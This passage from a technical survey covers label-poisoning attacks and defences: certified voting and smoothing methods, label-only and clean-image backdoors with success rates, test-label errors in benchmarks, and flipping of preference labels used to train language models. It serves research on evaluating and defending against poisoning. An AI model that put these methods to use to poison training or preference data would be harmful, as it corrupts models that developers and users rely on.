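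The best noise level depends on the number of flips, which a developer doesn't know in advance. With 47.5% noise, certified accuracy falls slowly as flips increase but starts 21 points lower. The classifier's input features came from a network trained on the other eight digits, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes to those digits' labels.

Rosenfeld and colleagues did not attack undefended models on CIFAR-10 or IMDB, so the next table has only certified accuracies.

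| Labels flipped | CIFAR-10, 1.2% noise | IMDB, 10% noise | IMDB, 1% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.80% | 75.85% | 62.75% |
| 10 | 71.58% | 70.34% | 59.80% |
| 50 | 68.00% | 58.06% | 56.86% |
| 100 | 62.34% | 47.88% | 53.92% |
| 200 | 44.93% | 32.63% | 48.04% |
| 300 | 25.20% | 21.35% | 44.12% |

On IMDB, both columns are below 50% by 200 flips, or 0.8% of the 25,000 training labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues attribute this partly to the features, which average the meanings of all the words in a review, including the many that have nothing to do with whether the review is positive or negative.

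Every figure in the last column matches a whole number of reviews out of 102, so the column probably comes from about 102 test reviews rather than the full 25,000. The standard error would then be about 5 points, which could explain part of the drop from the classifier's ordinary accuracy of 79.11% to 62.75% at a single flip.

Without a defence, models trained on small datasets can be much more fragile. When classifying dogs and fish with 1,800 training images, ten label flips per test image cut the undefended model's accuracy to 29.33%. Smoothing with 0.01% noise gave a certified accuracy of 86.67% for the same number of flips.

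### Groups of labels that vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certify more flips by training many classifiers on separate groups of labels. Their method for label poisoning has four steps:

1. Sort the training inputs by their content, ignoring the labels, and deal them out in turn to *k* groups.
2. Learn features from all the training inputs, again without labels.
3. Train one classifier per group, using these features and only that group's labels.
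4. Classify a new input by a vote among the *k* classifiers, with a fixed rule for ties.

Flipping a label doesn't move an example to another group, so each flip affects at most one voter. At worst, that voter switches from the winning class to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two votes. The number of safe flips is therefore half the lead, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

Suppose 50 voters classify a film review, with 31 voting positive, 12 negative and 7 mixed. Nine label flips could at worst move nine votes from positive to negative, and positive would still win 22 to 21. A tenth could make negative win 22 to 21, so the certificate covers nine flips. Ten flips won't necessarily change the result, because a single flip doesn't always change a vote.

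A certificate of this kind can cover at most *k*/2 flips, because even a unanimous vote has a lead of only *k* votes. Adding voters raises this limit but leaves each voter with fewer labels.

| Dataset | Voters | Labels per voter | Accuracy of one voter, on average | Accuracy of the vote | Flips at which certified accuracy is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
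| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |

On MNIST, each of the 3,000 voters has about two labels per digit and classifies 57.65% of test images correctly, but their combined vote is correct on 93.90%.

On CIFAR-10, label smoothing's certified accuracy falls to 50% at 175 flips, compared with 392 for 1,000 voters. Both methods used SimCLR, a way of learning image features without labels, so the features probably explain little of the difference. On MNIST, smoothing tolerated fewer than 200 flips, but it also used much simpler features there.

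Levine and Feizi's most striking result is on MNIST 1/7, where a specialised version of their method classified 95.5% of test images correctly and certified every one of them against 5,952 flips, or 46% of the training labels. This would make sense if the features alone split the images into two groups. The labels would then be needed only to decide which group is the 1s, which could be done by a majority vote over all 13,007. If 95.8% of the labels agreed, overturning the majority would take about 5,960 flips, close to the certified number.

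### Certified accuracy, worst-case accuracy and accuracy after an attack

For the same training method, test set and number of flips,

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy after any one attack.

Worst-case accuracy is one minus the worst error after poisoning (see the theory section), so no attack can reduce accuracy below it. Certified predictions stay the same under every set of flips, including the worst one, so worst-case accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy.

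The gap between certified and worst-case accuracy can be very large, because certified accuracy is computed as if the attacker could choose new flips for each test case. Suppose a model classifies ten test cases correctly, and a different single label flip would change each prediction. No prediction is safe against one flip, so certified accuracy at one flip is 0%. But an attacker with one flip can change only one of the ten predictions, so worst-case accuracy is 90%. An attack that flips an unrelated label would leave accuracy at 100%.

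A better proof can't raise the 0% in this example, because one flip really can change each prediction. Real certificates can also understate robustness because their proofs are loose, meaning that a prediction is safe against more flips than the proof can show.

Rosenfeld and colleagues estimated this looseness by attacking their own smoothed classifier on MNIST 1/7, again choosing flips separately for each test image. Accuracy under this attack was less than 10 points above certified accuracy, so their proofs can underestimate accuracy against this kind of attacker by no more than that. The test doesn't show how much higher accuracy would be against an attacker who must choose one poisoned training set for all test images.

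### Exact certificates for wide networks

An exact certificate gives the true number of label flips that a prediction can withstand, rather than a loose bound. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) gives the first exact certificates for neural networks. The derivation uses a known result that an infinitely wide network, trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine with a particular kernel.

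The attacker's problem has two levels because each choice of labels requires a new training run. For a support vector machine, a set of equations and inequalities describes the trained weights completely. Sabanayagam and colleagues replaced the training run with these conditions, so a standard optimisation program can search over labels and weights together. If even the worst permitted labels leave the prediction unchanged, it is certified. Otherwise, some permitted set of flips changes it.

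They tested graph neural networks, which classify items partly by the links between them, such as citations between research papers. In a two-class version of the citation dataset Cora-ML, with 20 labelled papers, certified accuracy with one label flipped was 79.1% for the most robust network and 22.7% for one that ignored the citations. Because the certificates are exact, looseness in the proofs can't explain the difference.

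The search can take exponentially longer as labels are added, which limits it to a few hundred labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) avoids this search by penalising large model weights so strongly that every training example gets the same weight, whatever the labels. Each label then raises or lowers a test input's score by a fixed amount, so with two classes the best attack flips the labels that most support the prediction.

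Suppose a review's score is +3.0, which means "positive", and the three training labels that most support this prediction contribute 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so the score drops by twice that amount. Flipping the three labels in turn lowers the score to 1.2, then 0.2, then −0.4. The third flip changes the prediction, so the prediction is guaranteed to survive any two flips, but not any three.

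This calculation is fast enough to run on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels. A single network trained on the whole set had a certified accuracy better than guessing for up to 1,000 flipped labels, twice the maximum that a vote among 1,000 classifiers can certify.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also use such counts to improve voting certificates, which assume that one flip can change any voter's answer. If each of the 50 voters in the earlier example needs at least three flips to change its answer, an attacker needs at least 30 flips to change the result, so the certificate guarantees the result against 29 flips instead of nine.

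With these tighter certificates, fewer voters can give a stronger guarantee. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the correctly classified images were safe against 219 flips with 10 voters, but only 173 with 1,000 voters of the same type. Levine and Feizi's ensemble still has a stronger guarantee than the 10 voters, because half of all its test images, including misclassified ones, are safe against 392 flips.

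The certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. A real network's outputs get closer to those of an infinitely wide one as its width grows, but at a fixed width the guarantee is approximate.

### One set of flips for the whole test set

Under a collective certificate, the attacker must choose one set of flips for all test cases, as in a real attack. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) develops such certificates for classifiers that are trained on different samples of the data and then vote.

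Suppose five voters, trained on separate groups of labels, classify three reviews correctly, each by three votes to two. Voters 1, 2 and 3 are right about review A, voters 3, 4 and 5 about review B, and voters 1, 2 and 4 about review C. One flip can corrupt one voter, which is enough to overturn any one of the reviews, so ordinary certified accuracy at one flip is 0%. But no voter is right about all three reviews, so a single flip can overturn at most two of them. The collective certificate therefore guarantees that at least one review stays correct, a certified accuracy of 33%.

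Sabanayagam and colleagues calculate exact collective certificates by using their program to find the largest number of test predictions that one set of flips can change. On the Cora-ML task, with four of the 20 labels flipped, certificates computed separately for each prediction guaranteed no predictions for any graph network. The collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would stay the same for every graph network they plotted.

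These certified ratios count stable predictions, whether or not they are correct. An evaluator with correct test labels can use them to guarantee a minimum accuracy by assuming that every changed prediction was right before the attack. If a model is 90% accurate before poisoning and at least 80% of its predictions must stay the same, its accuracy after poisoning is at least 90 − 20 = 70%.

Collective certificates may also rank models differently, but the evidence for this is weak. At two flips, APPNP had the highest separate certified accuracy, while SGC had the highest collective ratio. SGC's collective lead over APPNP was only 0.8 points, and results varied by around 10 points between runs.

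### What the guarantees cost

Voting lowers accuracy only slightly when the voters rely mostly on features learned without labels. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of voters from 50 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. Accuracy falls much more when each voter has too few labels to learn from. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, found that 80 voters on Cora-ML were only about 40% accurate, compared with 78.8% for one network trained on all the labels.

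Giving each voter extra labels recovered most of the loss. Each voter uses its own group's labels to predict the labels of linked papers, then trains on its most confident predictions. This raised accuracy to around 80%. The guarantee still holds because no voter uses another group's labels, but the method depends on linked papers usually belonging to the same class.

Voting and smoothing require a manageable amount of computation. Based on Levine and Feizi's timings, training 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10 takes about 5.5 hours on one graphics processor, excluding the time to learn the features, and many voters can train at once. Exact collective certificates require the most computation, because the amount grows with the number of test cases as well as the number of labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues used samples of 50 test papers on the real datasets.

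The guarantees also depend on what the attacker may change. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 50% at 392 changes if the attacker may only change labels, but at nine if the attacker may also add or remove training images, because the voters can then no longer share features learned from trusted images. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) considers an attacker who changes both the pixels and the labels of some training images. On MNIST 1/7, its method has a certified accuracy of just over 45% when 2% of the images are poisoned, slightly less than a classifier that always answers "1" would score. The older RAB method gives no useful guarantee once more than 0.5% are poisoned.

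Even for label flips alone, the number of flips certified is small compared with the number used in attack research. Levine and Feizi's 392 flips are 0.8% of the CIFAR-10 labels, while the backdoor attack described at the start of this report flips 1,500 of 50,000 labels, or 3%. Certifying 1,500 flips with Levine and Feizi's voting method would take at least 3,000 voters, each with about 17 labels for ten classes.

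On IMDB film reviews, the smoothed classifier's certified accuracy is below 50% once 0.8% of labels may be flipped. When Bal and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, their RoBERTa model lost only 0.8 points. The two experiments use different classifiers, so together they don't give both a lower and an upper limit on the worst-case accuracy of either one. An attack designed for the smoothed classifier, with one set of flips for the whole test set, would give the missing upper limit for IMDB.

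## Targeted label attacks that overall accuracy does not show

Accuracy after poisoning, whether measured or certified, is an average over test cases. It may therefore barely change when an attacker targets only one class, one particular input, or inputs that contain a hidden trigger.

Suppose a group of cases makes up a share π of the test set. If the model's accuracy on that group falls from *g*₀ to *g*₁ and nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by

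π × (*g*₀ − *g*₁).

Errors on the targeted group can lower overall accuracy by at most π, the group's share of the test set, even if the model goes from always right to always wrong on that group. One review in a test set of 2,000 can change accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. Clean-labelled test sets normally contain no inputs with a trigger, so the share of such inputs is zero.

High enough overall accuracy limits the damage to any one group. If overall accuracy is A and the group's share of the test set is π, accuracy on the group is at least 1 − (1 − A)/π. At 99% overall accuracy, the model must classify at least 90% of the cases correctly in a class that makes up 10% of the test set. At 92%, the minimum for that class is 20%, and the model could misclassify every case in a class that makes up 3%.

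### Flips aimed at one class or one input

Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, attacked a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. The data are about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, in six classes, with 84.4% cars and 2.7% trucks. Dahme relabelled some of the training trucks as cars and trained a small neural network three times at each relabelling rate.

| Labels flipped | Overall accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
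|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | About 0% |
| 48 (0.5%) | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 (1%) | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 (2%) | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme explains the steady accuracy with the class-share bound, the formula above with a class as the group. If trucks are 3% of the data and the attack makes the model misclassify 96% of them, overall accuracy falls by 3% × 96%, or about 2.9 points. Dahme considers this smaller than the variation between training runs, but gives no figure for that variation.

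Dahme's bound uses trucks' share of the training data, but the drop in overall accuracy depends on their share of the test set. On a test set with equal numbers of all six classes, misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, which would be easy to notice. The bound also covers only the damage to trucks, so overall accuracy can fall further if the label flips harm other classes too.

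Even with those qualifications, the bound explains only a small drop in accuracy, and the reported accuracy did not drop. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of about 1,440 recordings, including 39 trucks, which would be 15% of all the trucks. The poisoned model can have classified at most about 2 of those 39 correctly. If the clean model classified 31 correctly, the poisoned model lost about 29 correct answers on trucks, which should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2 points. Accuracy stayed at 87.6%, so the poisoned model must have gained about 29 correct answers on other recordings. These may have been cars that the clean model mistook for trucks, since a model that rarely predicts "truck" rarely makes that mistake.

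The other possibility is that the clean model was already bad at trucks, for example because it misclassified most of them as buses. The attack would then have had little accuracy on trucks to reduce, and would mainly have replaced one error with another. The clean model's recall on trucks (the share of trucks it classifies as trucks) would show which explanation is right, but Dahme doesn't report it.

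The arithmetic of the bound is correct, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much harm 48 flips can do, partly because doubling the flips to 96 did not change the success rate. The last row also lists 192 flipped trucks, although the training set had only about 182. The 0.5% rate sounds smaller than it is, because 48 labels are about 26% of the training trucks.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) compares how much label flipping harms different classes. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data, so a malicious participant can flip labels that nobody else sees. Flipping labels from one class to another lowered recall on the first class by more than 6% in most cases. The effect on classes not involved in the flips was about a tenth as large. With ten equally common classes, a 6-point fall in one class's recall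 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.6 points.

An attacker may want to change just one prediction, such as the decision on a particular loan application. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) looks for the smallest set of training labels that would need to change to flip a given prediction. Retraining for every possible set would take too long, so the method estimates how much each relabelling would change the predicted probability. The paper uses the result to challenge a model's prediction, but an attacker could want the same information. Overall accuracy is almost useless for measuring robustness to this kind of attack, whereas the certificates in the previous section give a number of label flips that an individual prediction can withstand.

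### Backdoors from labels alone

Jha and colleagues showed that an attacker can install a backdoor by changing only training labels. Their main experiment trained a ResNet-32 network on CIFAR-10. After training, they added a trigger to test images of trucks and counted how many the network classified as deer. One trigger was a faint wave pattern over the whole image, and another was a small black-and-white patch in each corner. The table gives averages over ten runs.

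| Labels flipped | Wave: clean accuracy | Wave: attack success | Patches: clean accuracy | Patches: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.38% | 0.1% | 92.52% | 0.0% |
| 150 (0.3%) | 92.26% | 12.4% | 92.37% | 28.4% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 92.09% | 54.9% | 92.03% | 95.3% |
| 500 (1%) | 91.73% | 87.2% | 91.59% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 (2%) | 90.68% | 99.4% | 90.80% | 99.5% |
| 1,500 (3%) | 89.87% | 99.8% | 89.91% | 99.9% |

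With the corner patches, flipping 300 labels lowered clean accuracy by half a point and made the attack work on 95.3% of triggered trucks. An accuracy score on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so a developer would struggle to notice the loss even with an unpoisoned baseline. At 1,500 flips, the loss is about 2.5 points, which a comparison with that baseline would reveal.

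The attack's success varied with the trigger and the network. With a three-pixel trigger, 1,500 flips gave a success rate of 29.9% and lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. With the wave pattern and a different network, VGG-19, the same number of flips gave a success rate of 69.5%.

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* independently reproduced the wave result. At 1,500 flips, its networks averaged 89.47% clean accuracy and 99.73% attack success over three runs. Attack success with the patch trigger was only 32.4%. This doesn't contradict the original result, because the paper used a patch in one corner instead of four.

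The same paper shows that clean accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a defence has removed a backdoor. It used each of two methods to choose 2,981 suspicious training examples to delete, and retrained the network after each deletion. Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, raised clean accuracy to 91.48% but left an attack success rate of 51.3%. A method that compares each image with the average image features of each class gave a clean accuracy of 92.31% and an attack success rate of 0.2%. The two clean accuracies differ by less than a percentage point, so a developer looking only at them would conclude that both defences had worked.

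In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the trigger is a feature that some ordinary images already have, and the attacker relabels the training images that have it. With 5% of CIFAR-10 labels changed, the attack on a ResNet-20 network succeeded on 89.9% of test images that already had the feature and 48.2% of images that the attacker edited slightly to add it. The paper reports these rates separately, and a single combined figure would have hidden the difference. This kind of backdoor does affect accuracy on the clean test set. If 5% of test images have the feature, the loss can be up to 5 points according to the formula.

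An attacker can reduce that loss by relabelling fewer images, as long as the model still learns the trigger. In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report an attack that succeeded at least 90% of the time and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1 point, after relabelling no more than 0.5% of the images outside the target class. At a relabelling rate of 0.1%, no class lost more than 0.5 points, so checking each class separately would not have exposed the attack either. In these tests, the program that adds the trigger received each image's true class, and Xu and colleagues did not test it with a guessed class.

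Xu and colleagues also tried five training methods designed for noisy labels, and none removed the backdoor. One was DivideMix, which handled random flips well in the results quoted earlier. The researchers suggest that such methods fail because they are built to handle random mistakes, while the attacker's wrong labels are consistent, so the model learns a false rule from them.

### A contrast with altered training images

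Khan and Abusaqer also tested backdoors on the three models and two datasets they used for the random label flips described earlier. They stamped a small white square on 5, 10 or 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. The attack's success rate was between 96.67% and 100% in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and poisoning rate. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point in 16 of them, and the largest loss was 3.3 points.

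The random forest seemed the most robust model under random label flipping, losing only 0.75 points of clean accuracy on MNIST at the 20% rate. At the same rate, the backdoor attack lowered its clean accuracy by 0.5 points and worked on every triggered image. Ranking the models by clean accuracy would have put the forest first in both cases.

Because this attacker edits images as well as labels, the experiment doesn't show that flipped labels alone could plant a backdoor in a random forest. The evidence for label-only backdoors comes from neural networks. Khan and Abusaqer don't report how often an unpoisoned model puts stamped images in class 0, but ordinary errors are very unlikely to explain rates this close to 100%.

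### Measures that fill the gap

| Measure | What it can reveal | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recall for each class | Damage to one class | Correct test labels and enough cases of every class |
| Macro-averaged recall, the plain average of those recalls | Damage to a rare class | The same |
| Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of a set of groups | Damage to part of a class, such as one director's films | Correct test labels and a list of groups to check |
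| Attack success rate, compared with an unpoisoned model | A backdoor, or an attack on chosen inputs | The trigger or the chosen inputs, the attacker's class, and a model trained on correct labels |
| Accuracy on triggered inputs | Any wrong answer that the trigger causes | The trigger and the correct test labels |

Macro-averaging gives rare classes more weight. If recall on trucks fell from 80% to 4%, overall accuracy would fall by about 2 points and macro-averaged recall over the six classes by almost 13. But with 1,000 classes, the macro average would fall by at most 0.1 points if recall on one class fell to zero, so the evaluator has to check each class's recall separately. Macro-averaging does not help detect triggers either. In Khan and Abusaqer's backdoor experiments, macro-F1, a similar average that also counts false alarms, stayed about as close to its baseline as accuracy did.

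Small groups make these scores noisy. With 39 test trucks and a true recall of 80%, the standard error is 6.4 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse but not a 5-point fall. The lowest score among many groups also looks bad by chance. If a model were 92% accurate in each of 100 groups of 20 reviews, its worst group would usually score 75% or less. Evaluators should therefore compare the worst group's score with the same group's score under an unpoisoned model or on a fresh sample.

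The right baseline for an attack success rate depends on the classes involved. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* found that a network trained on correct labels classified 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats. A 6% success rate after a defence would therefore mean that some of the truck backdoor had survived, but for dogs it could be the ordinary confusion of dogs with cats. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* compares its success rates with the rate at the start of training, about 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. A fully trained, unpoisoned model would have been a better reference.

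Evaluators should also run the test without the trigger. In one version of the truck attack, Dahme added a bright patch to the poisoned training examples. The poisoned model classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the patch had no measurable effect beyond that of the flipped labels. Testing only patched trucks would have made the backdoor look successful.

A developer with a clean-labelled test set can measure accuracy on each class and group without knowing anything about the attack. Testing for a backdoor requires the trigger, which researchers know because they chose it, but which the victim of a real attack usually doesn't know. Trying a few common triggers may reveal a careless attacker's backdoor, but a good result doesn't rule out a backdoor with a different trigger.

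### The claim "robust to label poisoning"

Accuracy on a clean-labelled test set measures general damage well, as it did for Khan and Abusaqer's linear models. One could argue that it was never meant to detect targeted label attacks.

This is a fair defence of the measure, but it doesn't justify every claim that authors base on it. An attacker who can flip 1,500 labels could use them to make the model classify trucks with a trigger as deer, instead of lowering overall accuracy. An author who has tested only overall accuracy after poisoning can claim that a method keeps that accuracy under the attacks and rates tested. The claim "robust to label poisoning", with no attacker's goal stated, also covers attacks on particular classes, single inputs and inputs with a trigger, and the author has no evidence about those. FLORAL's results, for example, concern attackers who want more errors overall.

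Certificates can support a broader claim because they hold whatever the attacker's goal. A developer can compute one for each input as it arrives, without knowing whether it contains a trigger. If the attacker stayed within the certified number of flips, no planted backdoor can have caused the prediction. Levine and Feizi's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 50% at 392 flips, which is more than the 300 that gave a 95.3% success rate in the table above. But the 392 figure is for images without triggers, and the certified share could be lower for images with them.

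## Test labels that are themselves wrong or disputed

Accuracy after poisoning, recall for each class and certified accuracy all depend on correct test labels. But test labels often come from the same process as the training labels, and some are wrong. Others are disputed because annotators disagree or the input fits more than one class.

### Errors in ten standard test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten test sets of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used Confident Learning to find labels that were likely to be wrong. For each test example, a model that had not trained on it predicted the probability of every class. Confident Learning used these predictions to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that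 many examples, starting with those where the probability of another class most exceeded that of the given label.

Five paid workers then looked at each flagged example or, in the two largest datasets, a sample of them. They chose between the given label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. The given label counted as an error if fewer than three workers picked it. On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong.

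| Test set | Wrong labels found | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB film reviews | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet validation set | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 585 | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw sketches | about 5.1 million (estimated) | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was 3.3%. This is a lower bound, because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet images, they found label errors in 16% of the unflagged ones. Northcutt and colleagues therefore estimate that about 20% of the ImageNet validation labels are wrong, not 6%.

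Many of these labels are disputed rather than plainly wrong. For 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet errors, most workers agreed on a single replacement. In 597 cases most workers saw both suggested classes in the image, in 293 most saw neither, and in 598 no answer had a majority. Of the 725 IMDB errors, only 173 (0.7% of the test set) had an agreed correction.

Poisoning research uses CIFAR-10 heavily, so the dataset's low rate of test-label errors is reassuring. The 54 known errors among its 10,000 test labels can change a model's measured accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points.

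### When corrections change the ranking

Removing the label errors hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the 1,428 images with an agreed correction, the ranking changed drastically when the corrected labels replaced the originals. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first.

Excluding the unresolved cases, these images made up 2.9% of the test set, too few to affect the overall ranking. Northcutt and colleagues simulated a test set with a higher proportion of label errors by randomly removing correctly labelled images. Once the corrected images made up 9% of the remaining set, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50.

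They suggest that larger networks learn systematic labelling mistakes more closely. The way they found the errors may also have affected the results. The suggested corrections came from a ResNet-50, so networks that make similar predictions had an advantage, and a ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images from scratch. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with suggestions from models, and labelled every object that stood out at first sight. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, which includes the 3.8% of images that showed no object from any ImageNet class. A third of the images had more than one valid label.

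| Model | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, new labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% |
| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% |
| SigLIP | 84.87% | 87.86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% |

Among the ten models tested, the top two and the bottom three kept their places, while the five in the middle changed order. DINOv3 led SigLIP by 1.6 points on the original labels but lost that lead on the new ones, where it trailed by 0.2 points, a difference that could be sampling error.

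The new scoring is also more lenient, because it counts a prediction as correct if it matches any valid label. Models that rely less on labelled training data gained the most, which suggests that models got part of their original scores by learning patterns specific to ImageNet's labelling.

Even careful annotators disagree on some labels. Estimates of the share of ImageNet images with several valid labels range from 11.0% to 33.3%, depending on who did the labelling and what they counted. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) compared earlier correction projects and found images whose labels those projects had corrected inconsistently.

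Label errors also affect test sets derived from ImageNet, including several that researchers use to measure robustness. Volkov and colleagues took the images on which GPT-5.4 and another model agreed, and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. The rate was 1.7 to 5.8 times higher on six derived test sets than on the relabelled ImageNet. They treat the excess as label errors, which assumes that the two models are as reliable on the derived sets as on ImageNet. That assumption is doubtful for ImageNet-A, whose creators chose its photographs because classifiers got them wrong.

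### A two-point lead with 3% wrong test labels

Suppose a developer trains two defences on the same poisoned film reviews and tests them on 2,000 reviews. Defence A gets 1,760 right (88%) and defence B gets 1,720 right (86%). The developer doesn't know that 60 of the test labels (3%) are wrong.

If the label errors are random, they shrink the lead slightly. By the noisy-accuracy formula in the theory section, a measured lead of 2.0 points corresponds to a true lead of about 2.1 points on average. Sampling error matters more. If the defences give different answers on 160 of the 2,000 reviews, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, so the lead is probably real. With 500 reviews and the same rates, the standard error would be 1.3 points, and the developer should not rely on the lead.

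Systematic errors in the test labels can reverse the ranking of A and B. A defence gains a point for each wrong label it reproduces and loses one for each review it classifies correctly against a wrong label. A's lead of 40 reviews disappears if A reproduces 20 more of the 60 wrong labels than B does. For example, if A reproduces 45 of them and B only 15, A's true accuracy is 86.5% and B's is 87.5%.

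Wrong test labels could easily distort comparisons of defences against label poisoning, because the defences differ in how closely they fit the training labels. If annotators often mistake sarcastic reviews for praise in both the training and test sets, a defence that fits the training labels closely will repeat the mistake and score higher for it.

If 3% of the test labels are wrong, no pattern of errors can reverse a lead of more than 6 points. For a smaller lead, the developer can check just the 160 reviews on which the defences disagree, because correcting any other label changes both scores equally.

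### Training sets with human errors

Some datasets pair training labels that contain real human mistakes with separately checked test labels. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They left the test sets unchanged and treated the datasets' official labels as correct.

For CIFAR-10N, three workers labelled each image. A single worker's labels were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority vote was wrong 9% of the time. A deliberately difficult version, which uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, has 40% errors. For CIFAR-100N, one worker labelled each image, and 40% of the labels differed from the official ones. Some of those labels are reasonable, such as "man" for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish, which CIFAR-100 labels "flatfish".

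Wei and colleagues also made synthetic versions that matched the workers' rate of confusion for each pair of classes. For example, the share of trucks labelled as cars stayed the same, but the mislabelled trucks were chosen at random. The next table gives accuracy on the official test labels for the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% errors. The synthetic column adds the paper's reported gaps to its accuracies for human labels.

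| Training method | Human errors | Synthetic flips |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3% | 85.9% |
| CAL | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| DivideMix | 92.6% | 92.9% |

With standard training, the human errors did 9 points more damage than the synthetic ones. The likely reason is that people mislabel ambiguous images, and networks memorise those mistakes more readily. The type of error also changes the ranking of methods. Co-teaching+ and CAL, which were designed for noisy labels, beat standard training by 5.6 and 7.7 points on human errors but did slightly worse than it on synthetic flips. A researcher who tested only on synthetic flips would have seen no reason to use either method.

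The pattern isn't universal. ELR, another method designed for noisy labels, did 0.5 to 1.6 points better on human errors across the CIFAR-10N versions. On CIFAR-100N, the gaps were mostly about 1 point or less in either direction.

Wei and colleagues tested on unaltered images, where human errors can do more harm than random flips because they cluster on ambiguous images and can shift the decision boundary. But Paleka and Sanyal found that random flips do more harm when the inputs are perturbed.

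Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs, has label errors on a larger scale, with an error rate that Wei and colleagues list as an estimated 38%, based on a subset with verified labels. Toner and Storkey excluded the dataset from their experiments because, they say, it has no cleanly labelled subset, although Chen and colleagues reported results on 10,000 clean test images from it. Nobody has correct labels for the full training set, so researchers can compare methods on Clothing1M but cannot measure how much the errors reduce accuracy. They can measure this on CIFAR-10N, where standard training reached 92.9% with the official labels, so the human labels, 40% of which were wrong, reduced accuracy by 15.2 points.

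### Preference labels without a correct answer

Developers also train language models on preferences. They show an annotator two answers to the same prompt and record which one is preferred. They can use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to get high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the labelled pairs. An attacker who swaps "preferred" and "rejected" on some pairs is poisoning labels, because the prompts and answers stay the same.

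The standard theory of preference labels, the Bradley–Terry model, assigns each answer a score *r* and assumes that

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)).

If answer 1 scores 0.85 higher, 70% of annotators prefer it and the other 30% honestly prefer answer 2. On a test set of such pairs with one label each, a model that always picks the more popular answer matches only 70% of the labels. If the original annotator was in the minority, an attacker's flip makes the label agree with the majority.

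According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), standard DPO treats every preference label as ground truth. The guide describes a correction that assumes each label was flipped at random with a known probability ε. If L is the loss on a pair as labelled and L′ the loss with the label reversed, training minimises

((1 − ε)L − εL′) / (1 − 2ε).

This gives the same average loss as training on unflipped labels would. An attacker who chooses which pairs to flip breaks the assumption, as with LN-SVM. The method also still needs a value for ε.

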